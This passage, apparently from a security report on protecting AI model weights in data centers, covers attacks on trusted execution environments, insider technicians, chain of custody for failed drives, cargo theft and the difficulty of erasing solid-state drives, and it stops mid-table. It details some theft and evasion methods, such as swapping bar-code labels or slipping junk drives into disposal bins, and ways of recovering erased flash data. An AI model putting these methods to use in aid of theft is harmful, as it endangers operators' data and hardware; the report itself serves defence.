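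Some attacks on attestation don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's part of the system, found it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Could a technician do this?

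KU Leuven names data-center maintenance staff as one possible route for the Battering RAM attack and warns that it leaves no trace. Replacing a faulty memory module would give a technician good cover, because the job already requires opening the server and handling the slots. An escort would probably notice a logic analyzer next to the rack but might easily miss a small circuit board under a memory module.

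For now, the attack that is easiest to hide works on older machines. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, while the TEE.fail attack affects later generations, including Xeon 6. But the TEE.fail attack involves connecting a laboratory instrument to a running server, which would be hard to hide in a guarded hall. Someone could build a smaller version, and a state intelligence service would have the money to try.

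The technician would also need control of the server's software, which is a real obstacle. Most technicians have no account on the machines they repair, so they would need an administrator's help or have to install a modified kernel during the repair. Two corrupt employees are harder to recruit than one, and a provider can reduce the risk further by ensuring that nobody has both physical access to the server and control of its software.

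These obstacles mostly disappear outside the data hall. A repair depot has the server, the instruments and plenty of time, and it can install any operating system. The processor still contains its attestation secrets, so a dishonest depot worker could extract a key and use it later to impersonate the server.

An attacker may not need a server from the developer's site. Anyone can buy a suitable machine, extract its attestation key at home and present forged reports to developers whose systems accept any genuine Intel processor. Guards and escorts can't prevent this because the attacker never goes near the site, so the developer has to check which machine is requesting the decryption key.

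### What the chip makers exclude

Intel repeats in its notice that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA's system needs a processor with a TEE to run the protected virtual machine, so with an Intel or AMD processor it has the same gap, however well the accelerator itself resists physical attack. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, writes that the threat models for confidential computing, the industry's name for this use of TEEs, have always excluded physical attacks.

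*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive physical attacks, such as reading memory after a power cut, from active ones, such as putting a device on the bus. Memory encryption is meant to stop passive attacks, but its makers exclude active ones from their threat models.

They are less careful about the difference in their advertising. NVIDIA says its product protects data "even from the host infrastructure provider", and that AI labs can keep that provider outside the trusted boundary. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. The trade publication SecurityWeek describes these TEEs as designed to protect data from malicious insiders. A customer could reasonably conclude that those insiders include the people who replace the memory.

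Schneier thinks trusted execution environments (TEEs) should protect against physical access, which he calls "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel and AMD had excluded active physical attacks from what their TEEs were meant to protect against before 2025, so his view is wrong as a reading of the technical documents, though closer to the truth about what customers were buying. TEEs were designed to stop the provider's administrators, who attack through software. They offer only partial protection against its technicians, who can touch the hardware, so a developer that counts a TEE as protection against all of the provider's staff overlooks many of the people most likely to open the server.

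A TEE is still worth having, because without one an administrator could copy the weights from memory using only a keyboard, possibly from another country. The known attacks on TEEs in current processors require both special hardware and control of the server's software, and the server is guarded. This makes theft much harder for an insider at a well-run site.

### Better encryption and tamper protection

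The most direct fix would be to make the ciphertext change every time the processor writes to memory. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this, but it protected at most 512 MB. Intel dropped this feature when it raised the limit to 1 TB for servers.

This is difficult because the processor has to keep track of what changed. If each 64-byte piece of memory needed an 8-byte counter, a server with 2 TB of data in memory would need another 250 GB for counters. The processor would have to look up the right counter on every read. It would also have to protect the counters, since an attacker who could reset them could restore old ciphertext.

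Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors through an update, so anyone who wants this fix will have to wait for new chips and buy them. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Another approach is to detect or prevent someone opening the server. Banks already use hardware security modules, small computers that store keys and can erase them if someone tampers with the case. Rob Stubbs, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, argued that protecting a whole system against physical threats would need similar mechanisms. But technicians have to open AI servers fairly often. If opening the lid erased the keys, the developer would have to approve the server again after each repair. That might be a good rule, but it would slow repairs. Soldering the memory to the board would remove the slot that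 an interposer fits into, though another reader pointed out that a remote customer has no good way to confirm that a server has soldered memory.

Apple has gone further than most companies with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too large for its phones and computers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of combining hardware certification with physical intrusion detection. Inspecting the hardware before installation could catch an interposer added in the factory or during shipping, and intrusion detection could catch one added later.

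Apple also designed the service so that an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. This protects users well, because breaking into one server yields a random sample of requests, probably with none from the intended victim. It protects model weights much less, because every server that runs a particular model needs the same weights. A thief can therefore target any of those servers, and needs to compromise only one if it holds a full copy.

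NVIDIA says its accelerators will help expand Private Cloud Compute. Apple designed the service around its own chips and may find it harder to inspect another company's hardware as thoroughly.

### Proof of location

Since nobody can fix the encryption soon, several groups have tried to prove that a server is somewhere attackers can't physically reach it. An ordinary attestation identifies the processor model and the software but not the building, so a customer can't tell whether the server is in a guarded data center or someone's home.

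*Proof of Cloud* proposes combining two signed reports, the usual one from the TEE and one about the host from the TPM, the server's key-storage chip. The cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to it. The customer checks that both reports describe the same server startup, so an attacker can't combine a TEE report from one machine with a TPM report from another. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google's cloud with Intel processors.

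*TEE Anchor* describes a check that doesn't use the TPM. Each processor has a unique built-in identifier, which also appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificate for it. The company that manages the server records this identifier and signs its own certificate for it. The customer then checks that the identifier in the company's certificate matches the one in the report or the chip maker's certificate, so a report from any other processor fails. In Sakurai's tests, this comparison added about 5 milliseconds, while producing a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Either delay would be acceptable for a model that runs for weeks, because it occurs only when the customer checks a server.

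*TEE Anchor*'s method also works on processors from different manufacturers. AMD has a key for registered cloud companies that serves a similar purpose, but it works only on AMD processors, and Intel's system for certifying ownership covers only Intel processors. An AI developer that rents a cage could use *TEE Anchor*'s method to certify its own servers without asking the landlord.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with a similar name, keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Members see a machine in person before adding it, may attach tamper-evident radio tags, and decide on additions by majority vote. This is slower and more expensive than a company signing its own certificates, but it doesn't require trusting a single company.

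These schemes work well against an attacker with a server at home but don't help much against a technician at the certified site. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines and leaves that problem to the organization. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company won't attack its own servers because it would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain. That assumption is sensible for a company, but it doesn't apply to a technician on a short contract, who has no stake in the company's reputation and could earn more from one bribe than from years of work.

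With proof of location, the developer still has to rely on badges, escorts and background checks. The TEE was supposed to reduce the need to trust the provider's staff, but its security depends on those staff not tampering with the memory. A certificate may give false confidence, because it would remain valid after a technician installed an interposer. If that technician extracted the attestation key from just one server at a site with 12,500, forged reports would carry the identifier of a certified server and pass both checks.

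The organization can limit the damage by revoking certificates, which Sakurai recommends when a server is retired, sold or compromised. Doing the same whenever a server goes out for repair would make sense, since the depot's staff could extract its key. The organization should inspect the returned server and, where the processor allows, reset its attestation secrets before certifying it again.

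## What happens to a failed part after it leaves the rack?

A failed drive may pass through half a dozen people's hands between the rack and the shredder, and any of them could keep it. Operators guard against this by keeping a chain of custody, a record of who held the part, where and when, from its removal to its disposal. The record can't stop a theft, but it can show that a part is missing and who had it last.

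### Following a drive and an accelerator

When a drive fails, the first step is usually a fault ticket. A technician pulls the drive out, scans its serial number and drops it into a locked bin. Somebody then decides whether to destroy the drive or return it to its maker. If the drive is returned, a courier takes it to a repair depot, which may refurbish it for resale.

| Step | Record that should exist | Loss that could go unnoticed without it |
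|---|---|---|
| Fault ticket | Server, slot and evidence of the fault | Theft of a healthy drive under cover of a repair |
| Removal | Technician and time, plus the server's own inventory | A drive that never enters the custody system |
| Serial scan | Serial number and scan time | A swap for a worthless drive |
| Locked bin | Count and seal number at every opening | Theft while the drive waits for collection |
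| Decision to destroy or return | Who approved it, and whether the key is gone | A readable drive that goes to the maker by default |
| Courier | List of serial numbers, signed at both ends | Theft on the road, with each end blaming the other |
| Repair depot | Receipt and test result for each serial number | A drive that a worker writes off and takes home |
| Refurbishment and resale | Proof of erasure, and the buyer's name | A sale with the data still on the drive |
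| Destruction | Certificate listing each serial number | A drive that the disposal firm sells instead |

A thief could defeat the serial scan by moving the bar-code sticker from the real drive to a worthless one. Reading the serial number electronically would be safer, but a dead drive may not respond. The server's inventory shows which drive left the slot but not which one went into the bin, so it helps to have a second person watch the drive go in.

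A failed accelerator starts on the same path but is much more likely to go back to its maker, because it is worth much more. Its memory is empty by the time the courier arrives, so the main risk is losing the hardware itself. The depot's test result is therefore the most important record, because a worker could declare a repairable accelerator scrap and sell it. The developer should also remove a departing accelerator from its list of trusted hardware, for the same reason it should revoke a server's certificate before a repair.

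### The missing drives at SAP

The German software company SAP lost four solid-state drives from its data center in Walldorf in November 2022. Someone moved the drives from the data center, which SAP considered secure, to an unsecured building on the same site, where a thief took them. Nobody physically checked people leaving the data center. These details come from a single report by The Register, which Malwarebytes' *Company finds lost SSD—and confidential data—for sale on eBay* (2023) and Data Center Dynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay* both retell.

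One drive turned up on eBay, where an SAP employee bought it and confirmed that it was one of the four. It contained personal records of more than 100 SAP employees. The other three were still missing when the story came out. According to Data Center Dynamics, this was reportedly the fifth time in two years that disks had disappeared from SAP's European data centers. SAP said it had no evidence that anyone had taken confidential customer data or personal information, which is hard to reconcile with the reported contents of the recovered drive.

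The drives were most vulnerable between removal and destruction. They were no longer part of a running server, so no software would have raised an alarm, and they left the guarded building while still readable. Destroying them inside the data center would have prevented this.

Two other cases came to light in a similar way. *Stolen CentCom computers found on eBay* (Ryan, 2015) describes the theft of five laptops from US Central Command in Florida, which nobody there noticed until a supplier saw four of them advertised. An official then ordered an inventory and assigned it to the employee who later admitted stealing them. In an older British case reported by Out-Law News, a former employee of the contractor Graphic Data reportedly sold a computer containing the details of a million bank customers. The buyer reported it, and a second machine was said to be missing.

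These cases can't show how often drives disappear. They became public because the thieves sold the equipment openly to strangers. Someone who wanted the data would have no reason to put the drive on eBay, so the theft would be discovered only through the operator's own records.

### When 200 drives go out and 198 are destroyed

Reconciliation means comparing the list of parts removed with the list of parts destroyed or returned. Suppose an operator's policy is to destroy every failed drive, and its technicians logged 200 removals last quarter. The disposal firm's certificates list 198 drives. The totals differ by two, but comparing serial numbers may show that a different number of drives is missing.

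| | Drives |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers in the removal log | 200 |
| Serial numbers on the certificates | 198 |
| Serial numbers on both lists | 197 |
| Removed, with no record of destruction | 3 |
| Destroyed, with no record of removal | 1 |

Three drives are unaccounted for, and the disposal firm reported destroying one that nobody had logged. Its serial number may be a mistyped version of one of the three missing numbers. It could also belong to a junk drive that a thief put in the bin to make the count match, so a matching count doesn't rule out theft.

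The operator should first look for the three drives in the bins, the storeroom and the returns to the manufacturer. If they don't turn up within a day or so, it should treat them as stolen. It needs to find out which servers they came from, what those servers had cached, and whether the drives were locked. Three data drives from one server could hold three eighths of a model, or 375 GB of the 1 TB example used earlier. If one was a boot drive, the operator should cancel every password and access token stored on it without waiting for the investigation. The custody record shows the last person to scan each drive, and the cameras may show what happened next. But if the site keeps footage for 90 days and reconciles once a year, most of that video will be gone.

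If a technician takes a drive and never logs its removal, the two lists will still match. The operator therefore needs a third list, compiled automatically from the servers, of every serial number that has disappeared from a slot. The Central Command case is a good reason to have someone who never handles the drives compare the lists.

Careless records would make all this useless. By the earlier rough estimates, a site with 100,000 accelerators would remove 1,250 failed drives and retire about 25,000 working ones a year. If 1% didn't match the records, that would leave about 260 unexplained drives a year, or five a week. Staff who had traced the first hundred to typing errors would probably not investigate the next one carefully.

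### Why makers want the part back

Many operators would prefer to destroy every failed drive, but the warranty may not let them do so for free. Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive* says that customers normally have to return a drive that fails under warranty to get a replacement at no extra charge. Getting the drive back lets the maker find out why it failed, refurbish it, and check that the customer isn't claiming for one that works.

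A customer can't wipe a drive that no longer responds, though its memory chips may still hold all its data. Dell, which sells a service to address this risk, warns that recovery technology has made data vulnerable even on malfunctioning drives. *Data Repair* (2026), a study of specialist repairers in Dhaka, independently supports the claim. It reports that police investigators with their own recovery teams often turn to independent repairers for help. The repairers also complained that half-trained competitors ruin data an expert could have saved. Recovering data from a drive its owner considers dead may therefore be routine for someone else. Encryption protects the data only if it was in place before the drive failed and the key is stored elsewhere.

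Dell's service lets the customer keep a failed drive, including one that holds model weights, and still get a replacement. The customer has to sign up before the drive fails. Dell EMC's *Keep Your Hard Drive and Keep Your Component for Enterprise* also covers other failed parts that retain data.

NVIDIA's retention services for DGX servers, described earlier, are also optional extras. Its standard support includes on-site part replacement by engineers and advance return authorizations, under which the new part normally arrives before the old one goes back. According to NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023), even the drive-only service requires an active support contract. It is less clear whether the broader service covers accelerators, because the datasheet refers to "eligible components" and "defective media", while an NVIDIA overview refers to "products". A developer that wants to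 keep failed accelerators should get the list of eligible parts in writing.

A site probably shouldn't keep many of its failed accelerators. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, gives a Chinese price of more than 3 million yuan for a server with eight B200 accelerators, or roughly $50,000 per accelerator. At that price, a site that kept 800 to 7,000 failed accelerators a year would give up replacements worth $40 million to $350 million. If a drive cost $1,000, keeping all 1,250 failed drives would cost $1.25 million. Because the drives hold the weights, it makes sense to keep every drive and return most of the accelerators.

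### What repairers do when nobody is watching

In *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry*, Ceci, Stegman and Khan (2022) tested how repair technicians treat customers' data. Between October and December 2021, they took laptops to 16 repair shops in Canada. The laptops were new, and their only fault was a disabled audio driver, which a technician could fix without opening any of the owner's files. The researchers had added revealing photographs (used with permission), documents and a cryptocurrency wallet, and had installed hidden software that recorded what the technicians did.

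Two shops fixed the laptop while the customer waited, and the researchers couldn't recover the logs from two others. One of those two said it had run a disk cleanup to remove "multiple viruses", although the laptop had none. Technicians looked through private data in six of the remaining 12 cases and copied some of it to another device in two. In one of those two cases, the technician took a file containing passwords. In three of the six cases, the technician cleared the list of recently opened files afterward.

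Half is a high proportion, but the sample was only 12 shops. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The devices were also consumer laptops containing photographs that might tempt a technician, and the technicians had the password. A depot worker with a failed server drive sees only a serial number and perhaps an eighth of a file. Professional depots may also have cameras and stricter rules. Still, the snooping happened at national chains and regional firms as well as small local shops, so using a well-known company isn't much of a guarantee against it.

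In a separate test, Ceci and colleagues asked 11 shops to replace a laptop battery, a job that doesn't require logging in. Ten asked for the password anyway. When the researchers asked how the shops kept technicians out of personal files, none described an actual safeguard, and one called it "an honour system". An AI developer can ask a depot the same question before signing a contract.

### The market for broken accelerators

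The repair trade in China shows that a broken accelerator is worth stealing. US rules forbid the sale of NVIDIA's H100 and A100 there, so the company can't legally repair them. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms do it instead. One was repairing up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair 200 a month. Together the two could repair 8,400 a year, more than the highest estimate above for a site with 100,000 accelerators.

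These firms also diagnose and repair faults in the accelerators' memory, though any weights it held are gone by then. The danger is that an accelerator written off as scrap in one country could be running again in another, possibly in breach of export controls. Nothing in the report suggests that the chips came from repair depots. Most were probably smuggled in working order and wore out from constant use, but a dishonest depot worker would easily find a buyer.

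### Theft on the road

Most of the recent thefts of data-center cargo involved new equipment on its way to a site. The security firm Overhaul has counted more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began tracking them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). The number of thefts has risen by 34% since 2024, and the value by more than 110%. Thieves stole $38 million in equipment in one theft in Reno this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

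Ordinary precautions have failed against these gangs. Wilkins describes an unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a site in Georgia. Another driver rammed the police car, and the trailer disappeared. When the trailer was found, $13 million in equipment was missing. In a similar theft of a $10 million server rack bound for Texas, somebody also manipulated the GPS tracker.

Some gangs have inside help. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an Overhaul executive who says gangs have penetrated the supply chain at all levels, including drivers and warehouse operators. Other gangs pose as legitimate carriers. In April 2026, the FBI warned about criminals who break into shipping companies' computer systems and reroute deliveries. Because the courier who signs for a part may be an impostor, the site should confirm each pickup with the carrier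 by calling a number it already has.

None of these reports mentions a theft of failed or retired drives, which are worth far less than new equipment. But thieves can't always tell what they are taking. The truck full of sand belonged to PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks and uses sand as test cargo. Thieves took two of its trailers, one with NVIDIA's name on the side, broke them open and abandoned them. A crate of old drives in NVIDIA packaging could also attract thieves, who might sell the drives or dump them by the road. An operator can avoid this by shredding its drives on site, so that only scrap leaves the building.

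### What comes back in

Any replacement part could also bring something harmful into the data center. A depot that can repair a part can also alter it, for example by changing its firmware or adding a chip, and so can anyone who opens the package on the way. NVIDIA tells customers in a service manual to install only replacements that it supplies. This keeps out counterfeits from unknown dealers but doesn't protect a genuine part from tampering between NVIDIA's warehouse and the rack.

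The SL5 draft would have developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physically inspecting critical parts before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The NIST text they build on calls for such inspections of parts that have been outside the organization's control, which should include anything returning from a depot.

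Each inspection method can miss some kinds of tampering. An X-ray might show an extra chip but not altered firmware, a firmware check might miss the extra chip, and neither is likely to find a small change inside the processor itself. Sampling is also weak against a targeted attack. If someone alters one accelerator in a batch of 1,000 and the developer examines 50, the developer has a 5% chance of picking the altered one.

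Replacement parts are few enough to inspect individually. A site replacing 5 to 22 parts a day could X-ray each new one and compare the image with one of a trusted part, which would be impractical for a delivery of 100,000 new accelerators. Keeping spares on site would also help, because the developer could inspect them before it urgently needs them. NVIDIA lets DGX customers buy and manage their own spares. If the developer picks a spare at random for each repair, an attacker who has altered one can't predict which server will get it.

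### Weights sent by courier

The SL5 draft would also create a new kind of shipment, of drives that intentionally contain model weights. It keeps the weights in isolated parts of the network called Weight Enclaves and, as RAND recommends, limits how fast data can leave them. Enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection. Any transfer above that limit has to go by encrypted physical media, "with appropriate physical safeguards".

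The draft doesn't define those safeguards, even though a single drive could carry a whole model past the cap. It is much stricter about cables: even encrypted traffic from an enclave must run through a hardened or alarmed conduit once it leaves the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance, but that rule covers the decision to send a drive, not its transport.

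The number of shipments could be large. The draft gives a speculative example of a model that trains at several sites, which exchange updates once a day on physical media. Two sites sending each other one drive a day would make 730 shipments a year. Destroying each drive after use would add 730 drives to the disposal stream, compared with the 1,250 that fail at the example site. If the sites reused the drives, each would travel repeatedly with old data on it.

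Encryption makes a lost drive far less serious, provided the sender transmits the key separately and only after the receiving site has checked the drive's seal and serial number. The receiving site also needs a digital signature to confirm that nobody altered the data on the way, because a tampered update could sabotage the model. The draft lists the rule's effect on distributed training as an open question, and the rule may make such training so slow that developers keep each training run in one building.

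## Why is a solid-state drive hard to erase?

A missing drive does little harm if someone erased it before it left the rack. Erasing a magnetic disk is fairly simple, because new data physically replace the old. The solid-state drives in AI servers write new data in a different place and keep the old copy for a while. A person who takes the drive apart can still reach that copy, even though the server no longer can.

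### Pages, blocks and the translation layer

A solid-state drive stores data in flash memory as electric charge trapped in tiny cells. In the simplest chips, an empty cell stands for 1 and a charged cell for 0. Many current drives distinguish eight levels of charge, so each cell holds three bits. The charge can last for years without power.

A solid-state drive writes one page at a time, typically 16 KB, but it can erase only a whole block of hundreds of pages. It must erase a page before writing to it again, so updating a page in place would mean first moving every other valid page out of the block, as Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*. The drive instead writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and marks the old page invalid without erasing it.

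Firmware called the translation layer maps the addresses the server uses to physical pages. When empty blocks run short, it copies the valid pages out of a block and then erases the block, a process called garbage collection. It delays this as long as it can, because erasing is slow and each block can be erased only a limited number of times. It also moves data between blocks so that they wear evenly (wear leveling), which creates more copies. When a block becomes unreliable, the firmware stops using it, and any data in it may remain there.

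Suppose an administrator wants to get rid of a small file containing a password.

| Step | What the server can read | What the flash chips hold |
|---|---|---|
| Save the file | Password | Password in block 7 |
| Overwrite the file with zeros | Zeros | Zeros in block 12, password in block 7 |
| Delete the file | Nothing | Zeros in block 12, password in block 7 |
| The drive eventually erases block 7 | Nothing | Zeros in block 12 |

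Overwriting the file ten times would produce ten pages of zeros and leave the password where it was. The drive could erase the block holding the password within minutes or not for months, and the server has no ordinary way to find out whether it has. If wear leveling had earlier copied the password to another block, the drive would have to erase that block too.

Drives have room for these leftovers because they contain more flash than their advertised capacity. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) reported a surplus of 6% to 25% in the drives they examined in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. At the same proportions, one of the DGX B300's 3.84 TB data drives would have 230 to 960 GB of hidden space, enough for at least one 125 GB shard of the 1 TB model. Wei and colleagues also saved 1,000 small files on a drive, took it apart, and found up to 16 old copies of some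 files.

### Magnetic disks and multiple passes

A magnetic disk normally writes new data to the same physical spot, so one full overwrite reaches everything except sectors that the disk has retired as faulty. People have argued for decades about whether one pass is enough, partly because Peter Gutmann published a 35-pass procedure in 1996. They worried that sensitive laboratory equipment might detect faint traces of the earlier data. Wei and colleagues, who had worked closely with several government agencies, knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk. One pass is therefore enough for practical purposes, and more passes wouldn't reach the retired sectors.

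### What happened when researchers opened the drives

Wei and colleagues' study is still the best-known test of erasing whole solid-state drives. They filled each drive with a recognizable pattern, tried to erase it, then removed the flash chips and read them directly. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200.

Of the 12 drives, eight reported that they supported the built-in erase command of the time. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the command had worked. The command reliably erased only four of the other seven. Two had a bug that usually limited the command to the first address, though they correctly reported the failure. The last one reported success, but all its data was intact and its file system still opened normally.

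Two full overwrites were enough to erase most of the drives that didn't encrypt their data. The second pass helps because the first writes only as much data as the drive's advertised capacity, which can leave old data in the spare space beyond it. But one drive still had about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes.

Wei and colleagues tried to erase single files from solid-state drives with more than a dozen overwriting methods, many of them from government standards. Every method failed, leaving between 4% and 76% of the file in its worst run. Overwriting the free space on one drive 100 times left at least 79% of the deleted data. They also put seven flash chips through a degausser, a machine that wipes hard disks with a strong magnetic field. All the data survived, since flash doesn't store data magnetically.

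These drives are now 15 years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current products. But the reason overwriting failed hasn't changed. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives*, a 2025 survey, still calls software overwriting ineffective and concludes that reliable erasure has to involve the translation layer.

Drives still can't easily wipe a single page. Wei and colleagues proposed scrubbing, in which the drive charges every cell in an old page so that the whole page reads as zeros. In today's chips, which stack many layers of cells, scrubbing disturbs neighboring pages. When Buddhanoy and colleagues scrubbed pages in chips with three bits per cell, the typical error rate in nearby valid pages rose to about 5% in one type of chip and 13% in another, while error correction normally fails at around 1%. A gentler version kept errors below that level but guaranteed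 removing only about 90% of the target data. A developer that wants to delete one old checkpoint should therefore encrypt each checkpoint with its own key and destroy that key.

### Traces of charge in erased cells

A cell that reads as zero can still retain a trace of its earlier value, because charge leaks slowly. Scrubbing turns a file's ones into zeros, but the original zeros have been losing charge since the file was saved and are weaker than the new ones. In *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, Hasan and Ray (2020) exploited this difference by starting to erase the block and interrupting the process partway, so that the weaker zeros turned into ones first. They had baked the chips for three hours at 120 °C to simulate aging.

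Hasan and Ray recovered 77.5% of the bits from a Toshiba chip and 53.7% from a Micron chip, where guessing would get about 50%. The method failed on two other chips, which erased too quickly for the equipment to interrupt them. They didn't try to recover data after a complete block erase, which they considered closer to true erasure.

In a newer study, *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, Buddhanoy (2026) tried to recover erased data from commercial chips. Buddhanoy erased whole blocks, filled them with zeros, baked the chips again and read them at slightly different voltages. Cells that had held different data lost charge at different rates, which made it possible to recover about 80% of the bits from a 176-layer chip and 70% from a 64-layer chip. Guessing zero for every bit would have been right for 54% of the test image. In one experiment that reached 70%, the data had been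 on the chip for only four days at room temperature.

This result matters because people generally assume a block erase removes everything. It is much less alarming for model weights, though. At 80% accuracy, if the errors are random, only about one in six one-byte weights would come back with all eight bits correct. Won and colleagues' small networks, which had four-byte weights, sometimes became nearly useless after far fewer errors. An image or text recovered at 80% accuracy might still be recognizable.

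Buddhanoy worked with bare chips holding unencrypted data, and the 70% and 80% figures are for one bit per cell. Complete drives also scramble data before writing it, to keep the charge levels even. *Descrambling the Scrambler* shows that the scrambling patterns can be reconstructed and are the same in every chip with the same part number, so scrambling adds little security. Encryption is a barrier, because encrypted data with a fifth of the bits wrong is useless even to someone who has the key.

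Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2011 experiment on current data-center drives that use NVMe, the standard interface in AI servers. Encryption is probably part of the reason. When a drive encrypts everything, a researcher who finds scrambled data on its chips after an erase can't tell whether the erase destroyed the encryption key. Because the evidence on whole drives is old and the newer evidence is about bare chips, an operator has to rely largely on the manufacturer's assurance that the erase works.

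### What the erase commands do

Most of the commands that seem to erase a drive leave the timing or extent of the erasure to the firmware. TRIM, for example, is a message from the operating system that certain addresses are no longer in use. In a test of 16 drives, *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) found that nearly all deleted data was recoverable without TRIM, and that up to 27% of blocks were recoverable with it, depending on the controller's manufacturer.

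*In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in eMMC, a standard for simpler flash devices. Its basic erase and TRIM commands let the controller postpone the physical erasure. After a Discard command, the device may even return the original data. Only Sanitize forces the device to remove everything that the host can no longer address. This matters because chips can outlive the devices they came in, and Schneider and colleagues found user data on 75 of 614 USB sticks sold as new.

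NVMe drives have a Sanitize command, as do drives with the older ATA and SCSI interfaces. *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from the storage-industry association SNIA, distinguishes Sanitize from commands that may leave physical copies of the data behind.

| Command | Effect | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Marks addresses as unused | Old pages, until the drive erases them |
| Format NVM | Resets the drive for new use | Physical copies outside the server's view |
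| Sanitize: overwrite | Writes a pattern to every physical location | Little, but it wears out the flash |
| Sanitize: block erase | Empties the blocks that held user data | Faint traces of charge, or blocks too damaged to erase |
| Sanitize: cryptographic erase | Destroys the drive's encryption key | All the data, in encrypted form |

An administrator who wants to wipe an NVMe drive should therefore choose Sanitize over Format, even though both leave a drive that looks empty. Combining a block erase with a cryptographic erase also works well. The block erase removes most of the encrypted data in case a copy of the key survives, and the cryptographic erase makes data unreadable in damaged blocks that the drive can't empty.

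Reading the drive after erasing it is a weak check, because the server can read only the data that the translation layer exposes. A large buyer could do better by repeating Wei and colleagues' test on a few drives of each model and firmware version before ordering thousands. If the maker allows encryption to be turned off, running the test that way would show whether block erase works. At the example site, which retires about 25,000 drives a year, a 1% rate of silent failures would mean that about 250 drives leave each year marked as erased but still readable.

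### Four conditions for cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase is attractive because it takes about a second, whatever the size of the drive. It also reaches stale copies, spare capacity and retired blocks, since everything there is encrypted too. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The drive or server encrypted the data from the first write.
2. The key was strong, meaning long and unpredictable.
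3. Every copy of the key is gone.
4. The firmware does what it reports.

If all four are true, the data left on the chips is useless to anyone who can't break the cipher, but the whole drive may be readable if even one is false.

The best evidence on these premises comes from Meijer and van Gastel's *Self-encrypting deception* (2019). They reverse-engineered the firmware of nine drive models that Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk sold between 2014 and 2018, and rated the encryption of five as compromised. Only one of the nine used NVMe, and they rated it "probably safe".

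The premise that data was encrypted from the first write held for all nine drives, which encrypted everything automatically, even if the owner had never set a password. It is more likely to fail when the server's software does the encrypting. If an administrator turns encryption on after a month of use, unencrypted pages from that month may survive in the hidden space.

Meijer and van Gastel found no weakness in how the drives generated their keys, most of which came from hardware random number generators. This matters because an attacker could regenerate a predictable key.

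Erasing a drive by destroying its encryption key works only if every copy of the key is gone. Wear leveling can duplicate a key just as it duplicates a file. On Samsung's 840 EVO, setting a password replaced the unprotected key with a protected one, but about one time in 20 the drive wrote the new version elsewhere and left the old one readable. Ordinary office use overwrote the old key within about a week. Samsung told the researchers that it had stopped moving the key from the next model on. During repairs, NVIDIA's replacement procedure turns off locking on all of an AI server's data drives. If those drives handled keys like the 840 EVO, locking them again could leave an unprotected key on a healthy drive. Copies outside the drive, including those in backups of a key server, must also be destroyed.

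Several of the drives checked the password but didn't use it to protect the encryption key. On Crucial's MX100, the researchers altered the password check in the drive's memory, and the drive then unlocked with any password. An owner who destroyed the password to such a drive might think the data were gone, but the key would still be on the drive. Replacing the key would erase the data even on these drives, so the flaw doesn't necessarily prevent erasure. It still suggests caution about firmware that outsiders haven't examined.

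These models are old, and some were consumer products that would not be used in an AI server. Their makers issued or promised firmware updates for models they still supported. Seagate told CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives were not affected, but Meijer and van Gastel had not tested any Seagate drives.

They advised owners to add software encryption instead of relying on the drive alone. This would help an AI developer with the fourth premise, because the drive never holds the software's key, so a firmware bug can't preserve it. But the developer has to manage the key carefully. While the server is running, the key is in main memory, where a cold-boot attack might recover it.

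### A drive that no longer answers

A drive with a dead controller can't carry out any of these commands, but someone could remove its flash chips and read any unencrypted data with the kind of equipment Wei and colleagues built.

Other failed drives still work, at least in part. Some start normally in another machine because the fault was in the server's slot. Others are stuck in read-only mode, like those affected by the firmware bug at Meta. It makes sense to try any failed drive in a second machine before sending it away, and to run Sanitize if it responds.

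If it doesn't respond, what the operator can still do depends on choices made before the failure.

| Protection when the drive failed | Can the operator still make the data unreadable? |
|---|---|
| No encryption | Only by destroying the drive |
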